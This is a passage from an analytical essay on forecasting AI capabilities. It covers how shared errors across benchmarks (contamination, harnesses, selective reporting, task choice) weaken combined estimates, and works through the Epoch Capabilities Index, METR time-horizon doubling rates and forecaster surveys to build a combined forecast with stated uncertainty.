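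remaining correlation = (r − d) / (1 − d)

If date explained half of the variance, adjusting for it would lower a correlation of 0.79 to 0.58. On an older leaderboard, Kearns's adjustment for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is the drop we would expect if size explained about 31% of the variance in a typical task.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) instead compares only models from the same period, using four benchmarks. The average correlation between them was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the next six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised once some developers concentrated on reasoning. But four models are too few to establish this, and scores close to 100% vary little, which can also lower the correlation.

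None of these adjustments fully isolates ρ. Two models released on the same day can differ in real capability, so benchmarks can agree on which is better without sharing any error. Adjusting for date can also hide a shared error. If developers train on more exam-style material every year, scores on exam-style benchmarks rise faster than capability, and the adjustment removes this excess along with the real progress.

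For example, suppose that across several years of models the shared error has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, so the benchmarks' errors correlate at ρ = 0.75. After the adjustment for date, capability has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and the noise still 1. The adjusted scores then correlate at 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which is lower than the ρ of 0.75 across all the models but higher than the ρ of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 among models of the same age. Shared error that grows with time matters most to a forecaster because it changes the slope of the trend she is extending.

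### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared error is contamination, which means training a model on a benchmark's questions or on close copies of them. Zhu looked for it in his study of AI prices, which uses ten "anchor" benchmarks to put old and new models on one capability scale. He checked whether models from different years with the same overall capability scored differently on an anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors he could test, even after he allowed for scores flattening near 100%. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too.

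Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six anchors. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But his estimate of how fast prices fell for a given level of capability changed considerably. The table gives the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price for the three ways of handling uncertain capability estimates described earlier:

| Capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
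|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Unadjusted | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Random draws | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The last difference has an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be zero, and this was the method Zhu had committed to in advance. (His leaderboard study quotes a single figure of 0.49 for the change.)

These figures describe prices, so they don't measure how much contamination distorted the capability trend. Using the unadjusted estimates, the average capability of the models on sale rose by a similar amount with all the anchors (1.48 standard deviations) and without the six (1.55). But removing the six changed the relationship between capability and price, because it changed how the models were spaced on the scale. Models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking as models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 10, so a calculation that depends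 on the distances between models can go wrong even when their order is right.

Selective publication, which complicated the time-horizon predictions described earlier, is another source of shared error. A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, cited by Kearns, found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons of commercial models on Chatbot Arena. In Zhu's price data, developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors but 19% of those on other benchmarks. The anchor scores, which connect old models to new ones, are therefore more exposed to this problem than the others.

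Benchmarks can also share errors through the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and collects its answers. As mentioned earlier, a better setup nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. If a tester uses one harness for many benchmarks, a model that works badly with it will lose points on all of them. Similarly, if the tester uses effort settings that give models little time to think, the scores will all be too low for a forecaster who wants to know what models can do at their best.

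Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as the same type of task or scoring format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. This could happen if, for example, a model loses points on every multiple-choice test, whatever the subject, because it ignores an instruction to reply with only a letter.

Faulty questions lower every model's score on a benchmark, which mostly makes the benchmark look harder and doesn't change the order of the models. They become a shared error when many benchmarks have them, because progress then appears to slow on all of those benchmarks as models approach the top. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions are impossible to answer correctly, and a model's success rate on the rest rises from 90% to 99%. Its score rises only from 81% to 89.1%. On the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index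 (ECI), that looks like about a quarter of the true gain. Epoch AI corrects for faults it knows about, as it did with FrontierMath, but undiscovered ones remain.

The choice of what to test can also introduce a shared error. Krakauer points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, and that AI companies then try to do well on them. A test that all models pass, or all fail, can't distinguish between them, so designers have good reason to pick tasks that current models sometimes solve. Zhu's rule for choosing anchors has a similar effect, because it requires recent models' scores to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points.

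This becomes a problem if new benchmarks concentrate on the skills that are improving fastest. In Krakauer's data, scores on a programming test and a hard general-knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.04, though this was based on a small number of models. If those skills are so weakly related, adding many programming tests could make an index rise quickly while general knowledge barely improves. A change in what benchmarks test is also one possible explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024.

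### Are 20 benchmarks worth about three?

Some sceptics guess that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth only about three independent ones. Under the formula for the effective number of estimates, this implies an average correlation between the benchmarks' errors of ρ = (20/3 − 1)/19 ≈ 0.30.

The high correlations between benchmark scores neither confirm nor rule out shared errors. If the scores on all 20 benchmarks correlated at 0.68, the correlation between their errors, ρ, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.68. The 20 benchmarks would be equivalent to 20 independent ones if ρ were 0, but to only 1.4 if ρ were 0.68.

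Epoch AI's two median rank correlations allow a rough test. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate general capability, so she counts any skill specific to one subject as an error. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, 68% of the variance in scores is common to all subjects, 11% is common only to benchmarks in the same subject, and 21% is noise.

If none of the 68% is error, the error correlation is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.21) = 0.34 for two benchmarks in the same subject and 0 for two in different subjects. Twenty mathematics benchmarks would then give only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, close to the sceptics' guess, while twenty spread evenly over four subjects would give as much as 8.4.

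But part of the 68% could come from the errors described above. The table shows how much difference this would make for 20 benchmarks spread evenly over four subjects:

| Share of score variance from errors common to all subjects | Average ρ | Effective number | Share of variance in the average due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 8.4 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4.2 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 3.0 | 81% |
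| 20% | 0.43 | 2.2 | 67% |

The guess would therefore be right if errors common to all subjects caused about a tenth of the variation in scores. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Even then, the average of the 20 benchmarks would measure capability much better than one benchmark alone, since capability would account for 81% of the variance in the average, compared with 58% in a single score.

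These calculations are about comparing models, while the sceptics' guess is about trends. Fitting a trend line to many models averages out much of the noise in their individual scores, but keeps any error that grows from year to year. Twenty benchmark trends could therefore provide even less information than three independent ones.

### What does one point on the index mean?

Another objection is that a capability index has no natural units, so two people can agree about which model is better without agreeing on how much better it is. The size of the gap on the ECI depends on an assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. On that curve, an improvement from 85% to 95% on a benchmark counts for about three times as much as one from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, under which the two improvements count the same, and it fitted the scores about as well.

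The problem is more serious if the curves can take any shape. An analyst can then stretch some parts of the capability scale, compress others, and adjust the curves so that they predict exactly the same scores. Progress that is steady on one version of the scale can therefore be accelerating on another.

For example, according to the line that Ho and colleagues fitted, models with ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150 have time horizons of about 8, 38 and 181 minutes. The first 10-point gain adds 30 minutes to the horizon, and the second adds 143. Neither scale is wrong, but the same progress would look steady on a graph of the index and rapidly accelerating on a graph of the minutes.

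Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this, because the index uses the same type of curve for all of them. Ho and colleagues leave release dates out of their calculation, so they don't force the trend to be straight, but its shape still depends on the curve they chose.

The usual reply is that the broad order of the models stays the same, because stretching the scale can't make a weaker model overtake a stronger one and different methods produce similar rankings. Zhu's capability scale, which uses a different statistical model and its own anchors, has a correlation of 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models. Much of this agreement arises because both scales rely heavily on Epoch AI's data, so it is better evidence about the effect of the choice of method than about the accuracy of the benchmarks.

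The objection matters only for some questions. Forecasting the highest ECI score at the end of next year doesn't require natural units, because the index defines the answer. Neither does forecasting whether next year's best model will beat this year's. But a claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before requires equal distances on the scale to represent equal gains in capability.

### Ways to estimate ρ

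An analyst can start by fitting an index and checking whether the residuals on different benchmarks are correlated. Correlated residuals are the sign of double counting described earlier.

However, residuals can't reveal an error that all the benchmarks share, because the index counts it as capability. If the index is the average of n benchmarks, each residual is one benchmark's error minus the average error, so anything common to all the errors cancels out. When the errors have equal variances and equal correlations, the residuals correlate at −1/(n − 1). With ten benchmarks, that is −0.11 whether the errors' correlation is 0 or 0.9. Residuals are also hard to use when models have scores on different benchmarks. Zhu had too few overlapping scores to look for patterns in the residuals.

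To find errors that come from a test's format, researchers can measure several skills in several formats. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this design in 1959, and Desai and colleagues adapted it for AI benchmarks. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80 when they share a format and 0.70 when they don't. Format then accounts for 10% of the variance and noise for 20%, so ρ is at least 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 for reasoning tests in the same format. It would be higher if the tests also shared errors that don't depend on format, such as those from contamination. Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of skill and format, but a developer could write the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-answer form.

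Past forecasts offer a more direct method, because the outcomes are known. The analyst makes n forecasts using only old data, for example by extending n different trend lines. She puts their errors on a common scale and calculates R, the mean squared error of the average forecast divided by that of a typical single forecast. Rearranging the formula for the error of an average gives:

ρ = (nR − 1) / (n − 1)

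If averaging five forecasts reduces the mean squared error to 60% of a single forecast's, then R = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5. Like the economists' figure, this ρ includes any lasting bias that the forecasts share.

A forecaster would need forecasts for many separate dates to measure the squared error of the average reliably. With only five independent dates and normally distributed errors, the measured value could easily be a sixth of the true value or two and a half times as large. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues had just three test periods. Backtesting also misses errors that affect the outcome as well as the forecast. If contamination raises this year's scores and next year's by the same amount, a forecast of next year's score can be accurate even though both scores overstate capability.

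Another method is to leave out a whole family of benchmarks and predict it from the rest. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports data that would suit this test, with results for every one of 65 models on all 163 tasks from 27 datasets, all run with the same software. The paper's method could use a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

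But they chose at random which tasks to leave out. The datasets averaged six tasks each, so many of the omitted tasks were probably very similar to tasks the method had data on. An analyst could repeat the test leaving out entire datasets, all the multiple-choice tasks, or all the tasks on one subject. If the predictions became much worse, the tasks in the omitted group would have something in common that the other tasks lack.

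That could be a real skill or a shared error. To find out which, she could use each version of the index to predict something outside the benchmarks, such as how well the models do real office work. If leaving out the family improved these predictions, its tasks probably shared an error. If it made them worse, the family probably measured a skill that the work requires.

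## Does combining protect against a change in the trend?

All the errors described so far are already in the data when a forecaster makes her forecast. AI progress can also speed up or slow down afterwards, and no collection of benchmarks can show a change that hasn't happened yet.

### Three parts of a forecast's error

Someone who extends a trend line can be wrong about how capable the best models are today, about how fast they are improving, and about whether that pace will last. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up:

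error variance = L² + (S × t)² + D²

L is the standard deviation of the error in today's level, S is the standard deviation of the error in the yearly slope, and t is the number of years ahead. D is the standard deviation of departures from the trend that begin after the forecast. The effect of the slope error grows with t because a forecaster who overestimates progress by 1 point a year will be 3 points too high after three years.

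In an invented example, a forecaster predicts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) one year ahead, with L = 2 points, S = 1.5 points a year and D = 4 points. The typical error is √(4 + 2.25 + 16) ≈ 4.7 points. If the measures' errors were independent, the forecaster would need four times as many measures to halve both L and S. Halving them would reduce the typical error only to √(1 + 0.56 + 16) ≈ 4.2 points. Even perfect knowledge of the level and slope would leave a typical error of 4 points.

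Over longer periods, the benefit of reducing L and S depends on the kind of change. A one-off jump in capability adds the same number of points to every later year, while a lasting change of pace adds more each year. If D stayed at 4 points over three years, halving L and S would cut the typical error from 6.3 points to 4.7. If D grew to 12 points, halving them would cut it only from about 13 to 12.25.

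Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree about the future protects in a different way. Suppose one forecaster expects a slowdown and predicts a gain of 8 points next year, another expects no change in the trend and predicts 14, and a third expects a speed-up and predicts 20. Their average is 14. If the gain turns out to be 20, the average is 6 points too low, while the forecast that assumed a slowdown is 12 points too low. But extending the trend would also have given 14.

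### The change in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To test their capability scale against this change, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models forward from the start of that month and compared it with the following year's results. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose the worst possible starting date, so this is one hard test rather than a typical result.

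The miss could easily have been larger. Looking back, Ho and colleagues estimated the earlier pace at 0.352 units a year. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 and used that rate would have expected about 2.2 in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. That gap corresponds to more than 10 ECI points. Combining more benchmarks would not have closed it, because no benchmark had scores for models OpenAI had not yet released.

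A prediction interval would not necessarily have covered the change either. Epoch AI has since fitted a line to the record-setting models that don't use this kind of reasoning, with a 90% interval for the next such model. o1-mini scored 136.6, just inside the interval. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, more than 3 points above the top. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a change in the line. Epoch AI also fitted the line to models from as late as February 2025, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had less data.

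Epoch AI uses the same method for its current line, which reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4. That interval doesn't allow for another change of pace.

### Detecting a change sooner

Combining measures can help a forecaster notice a change in the trend after it begins. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' capabilities and estimated the date of the bend from the data. The fitted bend was in spring 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or by a factor of 1.95.

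The researchers tested how quickly this method could detect such a change by running it on simulated data in which benchmarks got harder at a steady rate and models suddenly began to improve faster. The method reported a change when the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, provided that all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Averaging reduces noise, so additional benchmarks help most with detecting a change quickly.

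The method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and suppose the method always detects a doubling. After an alarm, she should put the chance at only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The real change in 2024, at 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2 that they discuss, so it would not have triggered an alarm.

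The simulation assumes a sudden change, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations might be more gradual. A public index will also show a change late if it begins inside a company. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic gave a higher figure for the benchmark trend than Anthropic's, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### A forecast for October 2028

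Ho and colleagues also made a testable forecast. They estimated that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) and extrapolated this trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI.

They convert the forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. These appear to be 168-hour weeks, so the horizon is much longer than 17 working weeks. Their formula gives about 1,920 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Rounding could explain some of the difference between 11 and 17 weeks, because an extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the predicted horizon by 45%.

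So far, progress has been close to the forecast. At the predicted rate, a score of 192 in October 2028 implies about 161 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI puts that model at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Extending Epoch AI's current trend of 14 points a year to October 2028 gives about 195, slightly above the forecast. But both projections assume that the recent pace continues, so their agreement is no evidence that it will. Ho and colleagues note that the pace could change if companies increase training compute more slowly or if AI speeds up its own development.

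### Is the acceleration one piece of evidence or two?

Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, uses the ECI as a check because METR's tasks mostly involve coding and AI companies focus heavily on coding. This check is weaker if a change in what people test could produce both accelerations.

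Suppose each measure has a 20% chance of appearing to speed up even without a real acceleration. If those chances are independent, both would falsely appear to speed up 4% of the time. A forecaster who starts with even odds, and who expects a real acceleration to show up in both measures, should then be 96% confident that the acceleration is real if she sees both speed up. If the same artefact would affect both measures, they would both falsely appear to speed up 20% of the time, and her confidence should be only 83%, the same as with one measure.

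Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the change is real. Epoch AI compared eight types of trend on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each type to early data and tested how well it predicted later results, mainly those within the next six months. For the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions stayed the same under four ways of selecting the data, although several other accelerating curves also predicted well.

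Noise in the early scores can't easily explain this. The most important early score is GPT-4's, which Epoch AI puts between 120.8 and 130.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 about 15 months later, so the pace between the two was between 0 and 7 points a year, at most half of the later 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* makes a different comparison, between about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but it uses models from as far back as December 2021 and advises caution with index values from before 2023.

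A shared artefact is harder to rule out. Many benchmarks created from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose models have always gained 14 points a year in these skills and 6 in everything else. If the share of an index's tests that cover these skills rises from one quarter to three quarters, the index's growth rises from 8 points a year to 12, although models aren't improving faster at anything.

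METR's suite could produce a similar effect. It combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and METR fits a single curve to all of them. If success rates rise more sharply with capability on the longer tasks, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach them. The ECI also includes METR's results, so the two measures are not fully independent.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such conditions. The result could mean that the acceleration is real but limited to certain skills, or that it is an artefact that doesn't affect WeirdML. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, reports that horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to almost 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A single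 curve fits the whole period well.

These results can't rule out an acceleration, however. The horizon doubled about every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, and then about every 4.6 months until Claude Opus 4.6. But the interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the earlier doubling time could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 months. Epoch AI likewise warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

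The dates don't settle the question either. Epoch AI puts the change in the ECI in April 2024, before the first reasoning models were released, and the change in METR's horizons in October, after they were released. The earlier date may be an artifact of the method. If capability jumps in September, a fitted line that can change slope but can't jump has to steepen before then.

Together, the two measures are good evidence that models began to improve faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. The two measures combined are only slightly stronger evidence of a general acceleration than either alone.

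For a forecast, it matters more whether the change was a jump or a lasting increase in pace. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that horizons at an 80% success rate appeared to return to their earlier slope after a period of rapid gains. The post predicted a slowdown because companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026.

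### Panels can miss the same change

Panels of forecasters can use information that isn't in any benchmark, such as news about a company's plans. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts:

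| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

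The median forecast was very accurate on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. There were 421 participants, so these errors can't be due to having too few. Some people underestimated Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores. Adding more participants with the same view would not have corrected that mistake. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected them later.

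These forecasts also came after the first reasoning models. When OpenAI announced o3, around the time of the survey, the best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The survey therefore shows that a panel can predict benchmark scores well soon after a trend changes, but not that it can predict the change.

The forecast on the revenue question was too low because both the starting figure and the predicted growth were too low. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times from the year-end figure. The outdated starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and the underestimated growth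 added a further factor of 1.40. An up-to-date starting figure would have removed about half of the error for every participant.

Specialist knowledge didn't prevent large misses either. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI compares this with a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological tasks.

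Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the January 2026 forecast mentioned earlier, of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon. She explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised this because progress might have sped up. She was in effect combining two trends. Within weeks, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released less than three months earlier.

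She knew the estimate was noisy, and she gave weight to other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser. But METR's November update put the longest horizon at about 40 hours. If that rough figure is right, her first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her revised one too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December.

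### Correcting for past misses

If a panel or a set of trend lines keeps missing in the same direction, a forecaster can adjust for it. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes a simple rule:

corrected forecast = average forecast + γ × (last outcome − last average forecast)

The factor γ sets what fraction of the last error to add to the next forecast, and the paper recommends starting at about 0.5. Its main example comes from Bates and Granger, who combined two forecasts of the miles flown by airline passengers in each month of 1953. The separate forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had a mean squared error of 150. Adding half of the previous month's error to the average reduced this to 103, a bigger improvement than the one from averaging.

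The correction worked because the errors persisted. If consecutive errors have a correlation of φ and no lasting bias, correcting by γ multiplies the mean squared error by:

1 + γ² − 2γφ

With γ = 0.5, this is 1.25 − φ, so the correction helps only if φ is above 0.25. In the airline data, φ was about 0.54, which predicts that the mean squared error would fall to 71% of its original value, and it actually fell to 69%. If φ were zero, the same correction would increase the mean squared error by 25%.

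Even in the airline data, the correction made the forecasts for some months worse. The average forecast was 20 too low in April, so the corrected forecast for May was 10 higher than the average. But the average for May was already 3 too high, so the corrected forecast was 13 too high.

The same danger grows when conditions change. In one simulation, the two forecasts' errors were strongly persistent at first and then became nearly unrelated from one period to the next. After that change, correcting by half raised the mean squared error by 11%, and estimating γ from past errors raised it by 21%. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, correcting by half reduced the typical error in one-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts by 14% outside the pandemic. With the pandemic included, it increased the error by 16%, because the correction carried the very large errors of 2020 into later forecasts.

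Correcting a forecast by its last error also works poorly when that error is old. Most of the benefit disappeared when the economists forecast four quarters ahead, and also when they forecast one quarter ahead using only the latest error known at the time. Someone who forecasts AI a year ahead has the same problem, because by the time she learns the size of her last error, the surprise behind it may be many months old.

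She also has to avoid correcting for the same miss twice. Suppose progress speeds up from 8 ECI points a year to 15, and she keeps adding 8 to the latest record. Her forecasts will be 7 points too low every year without the correction and 3.5 points too low with it. But if she has already raised her estimate of the yearly gain to 15, the correction would make her next forecast 3.5 points too high. It would also be 3.5 points too high if the extra 7 points were a one-off jump and she went back to adding 8 before applying the correction.

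The 2025 survey provides little basis for this kind of correction. Its median was too low on four of the five benchmarks and too high on the other, and all five outcomes come from the same year. One unexpectedly good generation of models could have caused most of the underestimates. A forecaster would need several more years of results to know whether the underestimates persist.

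## How would one build a combined forecast and state its uncertainty?

Someone forecasting AI capabilities has too few past outcomes to learn weights or corrections from her own record, so she has to combine estimates that other people have published. Suppose she wants to forecast how many times METR's longest reported 50% time horizon will double between November 2026 and November 2027.

### Eight published figures

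Most sources give a doubling time in days or months. A forecaster predicting doublings per year should convert each estimate to that unit before averaging. For example, doubling times of 3 and 6 months correspond to four and two doublings a year. These rates average three a year, or one doubling every 4 months, whereas averaging the times themselves would give 4.5 months.

In January 2026, METR published doubling times of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 4.2 months from AISI's own fit to METR's 80% horizons and 4.7 months from AISI's cybersecurity tasks, also at 80% success. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the judgements of two members, 4 months for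 Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Eli Lifland. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

The eighth figure comes from a capability index. It combines the trend that Ho and colleagues found, 0.55 units a year, with the slope of their time-horizon line, 3.69:

0.55 × 3.69 / ln 2 = 2.9 doublings a year

That is one doubling every 4.1 months. Their main text says around 5 months, but a footnote that does this calculation says 4.

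| Published figure | Doublings a year | Tests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024: 89 days | 4.1 | METR's tasks |
| METR, models since 2023: 131 days | 2.8 | METR's tasks |
| AISI's line through METR's 80% horizons: 4.2 months | 2.9 | METR's tasks |
| Kokotajlo: 4 months | 3.0 | METR's tasks |
| Lifland: 4.5 months | 2.7 | METR's tasks |
| Anthropic: about 4 months | 3.0 | METR's tasks |
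| Capability index: 0.55 units a year | 2.9 | 38 benchmarks, converted with METR's horizons |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks: 4.7 months | 2.6 | AISI's tasks |

Seven of the eight figures lie between 2.6 and 3.0. Six of them are readings of the same chart, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of a small error than it would be if the figures were independent.

### Tracing the figures to their data

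The AI Futures Project had earlier used 5.5 months. It gave three reasons for shortening this: METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, newer models had continued that trend, and a further analysis of METR's existing results also suggested a faster trend. All three depend on METR's measurements, so the two forecasters' judgements add little independent evidence.

Those measurements are sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks between one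 and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025.

The index uses many other benchmarks, but the line that converts it to time horizons reintroduces METR's errors. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on METR's old suite and 61 times as long on the new one, which is 27% more doublings for the same gain in capability. If the whole line steepened by that much, the index figure would rise from 2.9 doublings a year to about 3.7, without any change in the benchmark scores.

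AISI's cybersecurity figure is the most independent of the eight. AISI made its own estimates of how long each task takes and timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. However, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months. The latest models also exceeded both trends. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so this suite, like METR's, is now too easy to measure the best models well.

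### One mistake, many users

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a modelling mistake, a penalty in the fit that made its curves of success against task length slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and makes the estimated horizon too long, while a weak model's estimated horizon is too short. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

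METR's two January figures came out before the correction. The mistake also affected the horizons that Ho and colleagues used for their conversion line, and any other trend drawn from METR's chart. Comparing these figures would not have revealed the mistake.

In this case the effect was small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which over two years lowers the trend by only 0.16 doublings a year. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 from METR's later results, almost the same as before. Those results include newer models, which may have offset the correction.

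Other modelling choices could matter more. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR's task lengths are uncertain too. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are therefore likely to include many whose length someone overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. With METR's standard curve the cut is 36%, which would lower the end of every trend line that finishes with this model by 0.65 doublings.

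### From eight figures to three families

The forecaster can handle this overlap by grouping figures that share data into families. Her three families are the six figures from METR's chart, the index, and AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Averaging within each family gives 3.07, 2.93 and 2.55 doublings a year. Her combined estimate is the unweighted average of these three results, 2.85 doublings a year, or one every 4.2 months.

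Next she has to assume how closely the errors are correlated, because nobody has measured this. She assumes that each family's estimate has the same error standard deviation, σ. She uses a correlation of 1 within the METR family, so its six figures together are no more precise than one. This is slightly too pessimistic, since people who read the same chart can make different mistakes, but most of the error comes from the chart. She uses a correlation of 0.4 between families. Their tasks are different, but they test many of the same AI models and use mostly clean tasks with checkable answers, and the index relies on METR for the conversion.

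The standard error of the combined estimate is then:

σ√[(1 + 2 × 0.4)/3] = 0.77σ

If she had treated all eight figures as independent, she would have calculated a standard error of σ/√8 = 0.35σ, less than half the value for the three families. The three families carry about as much information as 1.7 independent estimates. A plain average of the eight figures would also be less accurate than the average of the families, because it gives METR's chart three quarters of the weight. Its standard error would be 0.87σ.

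The estimate is fairly stable. If METR's figure since 2024 were used to represent its whole family of estimates, the average would rise to 3.2 doublings a year. Using other or newer figures barely changes the estimate. METR's November 2026 update reportedly gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and AISI's line through METR's horizons gives 4 months when it includes Mythos Preview, down from its value without that model. Together with Poleg's figure, these average 3.05 doublings a year. Epoch AI's current trend of 14 index points a year converts to 3.1.

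For the cybersecurity family, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study in which Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Averaging this with AISI's figure gives 2.3 doublings a year for cybersecurity, and the average across the three families is then 2.8. This stability is only mildly reassuring, because most of the new figures rely on the same suites or methods as the old ones.

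### Turning the estimate into a range

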